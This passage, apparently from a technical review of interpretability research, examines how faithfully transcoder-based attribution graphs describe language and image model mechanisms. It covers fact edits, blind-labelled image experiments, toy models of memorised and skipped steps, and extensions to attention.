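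Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, found a larger disagreement by changing the model and keeping the transcoder fixed. They edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, a method that alters MLP weights in several layers. One edit, for example, made the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". They built graphs of the original and edited models with the same CLT, which had been trained on the original. Across 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact dropped by about 0.3, but completeness dropped by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

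Friedman and Song infer that the error nodes absorb whatever the CLT can no longer model. This fits how the scores are calculated, since one badly reconstructed stage breaks every path that passes through it but leaves the inputs to most other nodes well explained. Someone who looked only at completeness would hardly notice that the CLT no longer fitted the part of the model that produced the answer.

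Their patching experiments also give independent evidence about influence. For 24 edits, they selected the 5% of features that changed most between the two graphs, weighted by their change in influence, and compared them with equally large sets chosen by influence alone. In the original model, suppressing either set lowered the old answer's logit by about the same amount, 42.4 for the changed features and 41.3 for the influential ones. With a stricter filter on which changes counted, the influential features lowered it more. The changed features raised the new answer's logit more, by 9.98 compared with 5.90. Influence thus seems to be a good guide to which features support an existing answer, but a poorer guide to which would produce a different one.

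### Blind labels and matched controls

The most careful published design for testing what graphs add to simpler methods comes from work on image models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, which generates a picture from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one step, but the researchers judged their interventions by the finished image.

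They turned ten of their experiments into grids of prompts and random seeds, and had people label 4,099 pairs of images, one with the intervention and one without. The annotators answered a fixed question without knowing which intervention they were looking at. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71 to 0.80). The other five experiments had only one annotator.

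Several tests included a condition in which the graph predicted no effect. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the attribution in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last, so changes to text features should work only in the early steps. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none of 36. In another test, raising the feature for "right" and lowering the one for "left" moved a red object to the right in 85% of images. Raising "left" and lowering "right" when the object was already on the left changed nothing in 97.5%.

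Mazur and colleagues tested whether using the graph to choose features works better than using simpler rules. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when prompted for a white one. They suppressed an image feature for red and three text features each time, varying only how they picked the text features. Each row below covers 8 prompts with 30 seeds each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
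|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three from a contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph beat simple co-activation by 5.4 points on colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage in leaving the object intact, though this result depends on one annotator's labels. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. On two other image models, with the same automatic labeller, the graph's advantage was larger on both measures. For example, on FLUX.1 dev it gave the right colour in 81.9% of the cases that showed the bias,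 compared with 62.7% for co-activation.

Some predictions failed. The graph for a prompt about five apples contained features for several neighbouring numbers, which suggested that the model miscounted because its idea of "five" was blurred. Amplifying "five" should then have brought the count closer to five, but it raised the average number of objects from 5.31 to 6.44. Larger number words did produce more objects, so the features seem to represent which numbers are larger but not their exact values.

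The design also has limits. The researchers searched about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their cases, though they kept a graph because it suggested a testable idea, not because the test later succeeded. They used strong interventions, with multipliers as large as −80, and usually tried only one or two strengths. For image features, error nodes still accounted for 30% of the activity the graphs were meant to explain. Nobody has shown that the results carry over to language models, but the study's blind scoring, fixed number of features, and rival rules for choosing them would all work on text.

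### Circuits made of neurons

Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons would remove some of the uncertainty, because there would be no transcoder to check and no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is more practical than researchers had assumed. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as a few active features but, unlike transcoders, don't model the layer's computation. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

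Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) also traced a model's computation on the task of going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and changed the model's output by steering these neurons. This result supports the two-step account of such prompts without relying on a transcoder, but it doesn't confirm any particular transcoder graph.

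Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than both cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on their measures. This is compatible with the result from Arora and colleagues because the methods differed. Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, whereas Arora and colleagues used gradients to find the neurons that mattered for a task and compared them with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. A neuron circuit can also be causally accurate but hard to interpret.

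### Tests for whole-task circuits

Researchers who studied circuits before attribution graphs faced similar problems. They usually looked for a set of attention heads or MLP layers that performs a task across many prompts, and judged the set by three standards. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. It is complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary ones. This kind of completeness is largely unrelated to an attribution graph's completeness score, because a graph could have no error nodes and still omit a backup route that was inactive on its prompt.

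In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned standards of this kind into formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether any part of it is redundant. They applied the tests to artificial circuits and to ones that others had found in transformers. The same year, Miller and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation. A researcher who removes a component has to put something in its place, such as zero, its average value or its value on another prompt, and each choice tests something slightly different. Attribution graphs have the same problem, so a score from setting features to zero need not match one from reversing their sign.

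Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses a different weakness, the habit of reporting an average from a limited number of interventions as though it were exact. The method requires researchers to state which inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and which interventions $\Pi$ a claim covers, and to choose a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is then

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

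the average score over that whole population of tests. The method gives an interval that contains $\theta$ with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they like them. They may also concentrate on likely failures, provided that they reweight those results to match the original population.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Each test restored the circuit's heads to their normal values during a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. The 13-head circuit recovered an average of 97.2%, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. A 3-head circuit passed the same threshold after 110 tests. Both results are statistically sound,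 but they don't show which circuit better describes the mechanism. Restoring a set of heads can show that they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, but it can't rule out that other heads in the model also contribute to it.

The guarantee also applies only to the stated interventions. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared simplified versions of the network with the original while swapping internal values between two inputs. One simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee writes that the method solves an estimation problem but not an identification problem, meaning that it can't establish that the chosen score measures the right mechanism.

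Asiaee did not apply the method to attribution graphs, but its simplest formula gives a wide margin of error for 20 prompts. With a fixed number $n$ of independent tests, the 95% margin is $\sqrt{\log(40)/(2n)}$, so a score from 0 to 1 measured on 20 prompts has a margin of about ±0.30. Asiaee's more refined intervals are narrower when results vary little. Researchers who try several layer ranges and report the best would need a wider margin, because the simple formula assumes that they chose the test in advance.

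## Can a graph pass these tests and still describe the wrong mechanism?

Training transcoders on small models whose mechanisms are already known can show how transcoders go wrong. In one such toy model, the transcoder memorises an answer that the model computes, and in another it skips a step of the model's computation.

### A memorised input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a model that outputs the absolute value of every number in its input. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

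$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. On random inputs, transcoders easily learned this solution. Olah then added one repeated input, $p$, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$ to the output.

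Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature activates at 1 and outputs $p$, the correct answer. The feature is inactive whenever the first three numbers add up to 2 or less. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

The underlying model treats $p$ like any other input, so this feature is unfaithful. Training still favours it because it replaces three active features with one. The amount of memorisation depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, so training may also favour memorisation in transcoders for language models.

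The problem can be detected from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, but not from reconstruction error, because the output on $p$ is correct. In the underlying model, changing the second number affects only the second output. In the memorised feature, changing any of the first three numbers affects all three outputs, so a graph would contain causal links that don't exist in the model.

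Olah's partial remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, $\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{Transcoder} \rVert_F^2$. Computing both matrices in full takes a lot of compute, so training multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which is equivalent on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left the features for the first three numbers slightly distorted.

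A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without describing the right mechanism, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. And a perfect match to the Jacobian may be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will include small effects unrelated to the feature in use. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and it leaves open how well the remedy works on real models.

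### A skipped step

Transcoders must match the model layer by layer, which limits how much their mechanisms can differ from the model's. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms that have the same memory contents after every step, and so are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained because its early features can directly write the outputs of later layers.

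*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the consequence in a hand-built model of the formula (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only when the two inputs in each pair differ.

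The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them covered the four inputs for which the formula is true, and each wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false. A graph made with this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer, although in the model the answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) kept the second step.

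Suppressing features would not expose the mistake. Suppose a researcher suppresses the CLT feature for one of the true inputs. If the change applies only to the first layer, the intermediate values shrink and the second-layer neuron weakens the answer. If the researcher clamps both layers, the feature's own decoder vector subtracts the answer. The result agrees with the wrong graph in both cases.

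The sparsity penalty explains why a CLT would learn this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the length of its decoder vectors joined into one vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joined length of 2, the square root of 4, while four separate features, one in each layer, would have a combined length of 4. Some CLTs limit only the number of active features, so the extra decoders aren't penalised at all. Training therefore favours an early feature with many decoders over a chain of features that reconstructs the outputs equally well.

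A lookup table usually needs many more features than a step-by-step computation, which creates some pressure against lookup tables. With only 16 possible inputs, 32 features were more than enough for one. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible for the far larger range of inputs to a language model.

### Signs of skipped steps in real models

Since the true mechanisms of language models are unknown, the same researchers looked for indirect evidence. They trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number in the PLTs was similar across layers. They also made graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B and added up each layer's contribution to the top answer. With PLTs, the total grew steadily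 with depth, while with the CLT, almost all of it came from the first two layers.

These patterns fit the theory, but a CLT that worked as intended could produce them too. A CLT is meant to merge chains of similar features, such as the seven Copenhagen features in the PLT graph described earlier, and a merged feature can look like a shortcut. But in that example, Ameisen and colleagues report that the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is unfaithful if the exchange also happens in the underlying model. In the Gemma comparison, different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the gap could also come from differences in training.

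The PLT and CLT graphs disagree most clearly on the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that much of the prediction comes from general grammar, with a memorised correction added. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" feature connects mainly to features in the first two layers that represent individual tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests pure memorisation.

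The researchers tested the verb features on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Mild negative steering changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This favours the PLT account, because the features matter in text that Gemma can't have memorised. However, they act close to the output, so steering them shows little about how Gemma computes them when it processes the real licence. The researchers concede that the CLT could be right here and that the PLT's intermediate features could be spurious.

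In an online discussion, one commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy model numbers other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT fails. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still work differently. If a graph is used to predict errors, a difference that never affects behaviour is harmless, but it matters if the graph is meant to show whether a model really carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

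The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise the decoder for each layer separately, so that four decoders incur the same penalty as four features. They had not tried it, but another commenter had experimented with it a little on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were distributed across layers. If the low penalty on extra decoders were the main reason active features concentrate in early layers, the change should have reduced that concentration. One informal trial is not conclusive, but it suggests that the penalty may be only part of the cause. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but would also break up some legitimate merges.

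### Missing attention

Even a graph whose edges are all correct can miss the most important step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. The model attends to that word because it came after "Aunt" earlier in the text, a pattern called induction. The graph leaves out this reason because it treats attention as fixed.

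The same happens when Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how Haiku chose it over the others. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this gap made graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover attention. Before normalisation, the score that an attention head gives to position $k$ when it looks back from position $q$ is

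$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ comes from the model's own weights. If the residual streams are sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for biases and errors. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. To keep this manageable, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. As a result, the effects through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be specific to the prompt.

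The researchers tested several of the resulting explanations on Haiku. In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads attend to "Sally" because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this feature from only the calculation of the attention scores, in 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku began to predict generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend to tokens with features that represent a correct answer. Haiku's choice changed when the researchers suppressed these features on option B and injected them on another option. Error nodes prevented them from tracing how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct.

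Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responds when the colour and the fruit match, and another when they don't. Both sets carry information from similar banana features, so a graph that leaves out attention would hide the difference between them. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer to "No". The researchers had guessed that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

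This repair is incomplete. A head's attention also depends on competition between positions, and the researchers have no automatic way to find the features that kept attention away from other positions. They also left the role of word order in the induction example for later work.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces attention as well as the MLPs. Its Complete Replacement Models contain sparse attention units called Lorsa, which appear as nodes in the graph together with the pairs of features that direct their attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced support for these graphs on Qwen3-1.7B but reported no intervention tests. Such tests matter even more here than for Kamath and colleagues' method, which uses the model's actual attention weights, because Lorsa units are another trained substitute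 that could be unfaithful in its own ways.

A third approach changes the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average to account for 90% of it. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.

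### Suppressed features and lost geometry

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these features, which the graph normally leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method works when the researcher already has a suitable contrast in mind, but finding important suppressed features without one remains an open problem.

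Error nodes leave a more visible gap, so readers are unlikely to mistake the graph for a full explanation. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

It is harder to notice when a graph loses the geometry of a representation. Kantamneni and colleagues have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and can add them using trigonometric operations. Graphs for addition instead contain lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures into separate features like these, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Interventions such as those on 36+59 may still succeed, because a feature that covers a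 small part of the helix can have the right effect on a particular sum.

Olah considers this kind of problem less serious than unfaithfulness, because if many separate features approximate a curve accurately, the graph is harder to understand but still largely true. That seems right for a single sum. It is less convincing when someone uses the graph to explain how a model adds in general, since a table of cases and a rotation along a spiral are different algorithms.

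Sparse features can make other general mechanisms look like collections of special cases. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* likewise notes that sparse substitutes may break up a mechanism differently than the model does. Comparing graphs from many related prompts is the natural check, because it may reveal a common structure that no single graph contains.

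### Several circuits for one behaviour

Matching outputs may not be enough to identify one mechanism, even in a tiny network. Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every subcircuit (every selection of its neurons and connections). Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, replicating a finding by Méloux and colleagues. Choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one, because some had the same number of connections in different arrangements.

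Adding noise and trying inputs far outside the normal range did not settle the question either. In a version of the network trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit matched the full network better under noise, while another matched it better on the out-of-range inputs.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply a similar argument to attribution graphs. They write that a graph first explains the substitute model, and they compare relying on it to how biologists study one organism to draw conclusions about another. They accept that interventions help, since Haiku, not the transcoder, answered "Sacramento" when researchers swapped Texas for California. A bad substitute would tend to predict effects that never appear. But the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld think interventions reduce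 the problem without removing it. The (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) model supports their view, because suppressing a CLT feature has the predicted effect even though the graph omits a step.

### Tests for particular failures

Researchers can expose a skipped step by leaving an earlier layer's output in place but hiding it from a later layer. In the toy model, hiding the first layer's output from the second makes the answer disappear. The answer would survive if it came straight from the inputs, as it does in the CLT's graph. The test is easy in the toy model because every intermediate value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, researchers would first have to identify the intermediate signal, perhaps with a PLT, and then remove it from the later layer's input without disturbing anything else.

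Comparing graphs from PLTs and CLTs takes less work than such an experiment and can show where one is worthwhile. Agreement between the graphs is only modest evidence, because both types of transcoder are trained to be sparse and could memorise the same repeated text. Neurons offer a more independent comparison. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as pruned sets of neurons, but that replacement models built from transcoders departed much further from the original model's predictions than those built from neurons.

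Unfamiliar inputs are the best check for memorisation. Changing one of the three numbers in Olah's repeated input would show that the outputs respond separately, which contradicts what the memorised feature predicts. For the MIT licence, researchers could change one verb at a time and compare Gemma's response with the predictions of both graphs. A failed prediction would still need interpretation, because a transcoder may lack the features for unusual text, as with the scrambled malware request.

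Researchers can check for missing attention by repeating an intervention with attention running normally. If the result changes greatly, the graph built with frozen attention has left out something important. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because other heads can compensate. In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the other heads.
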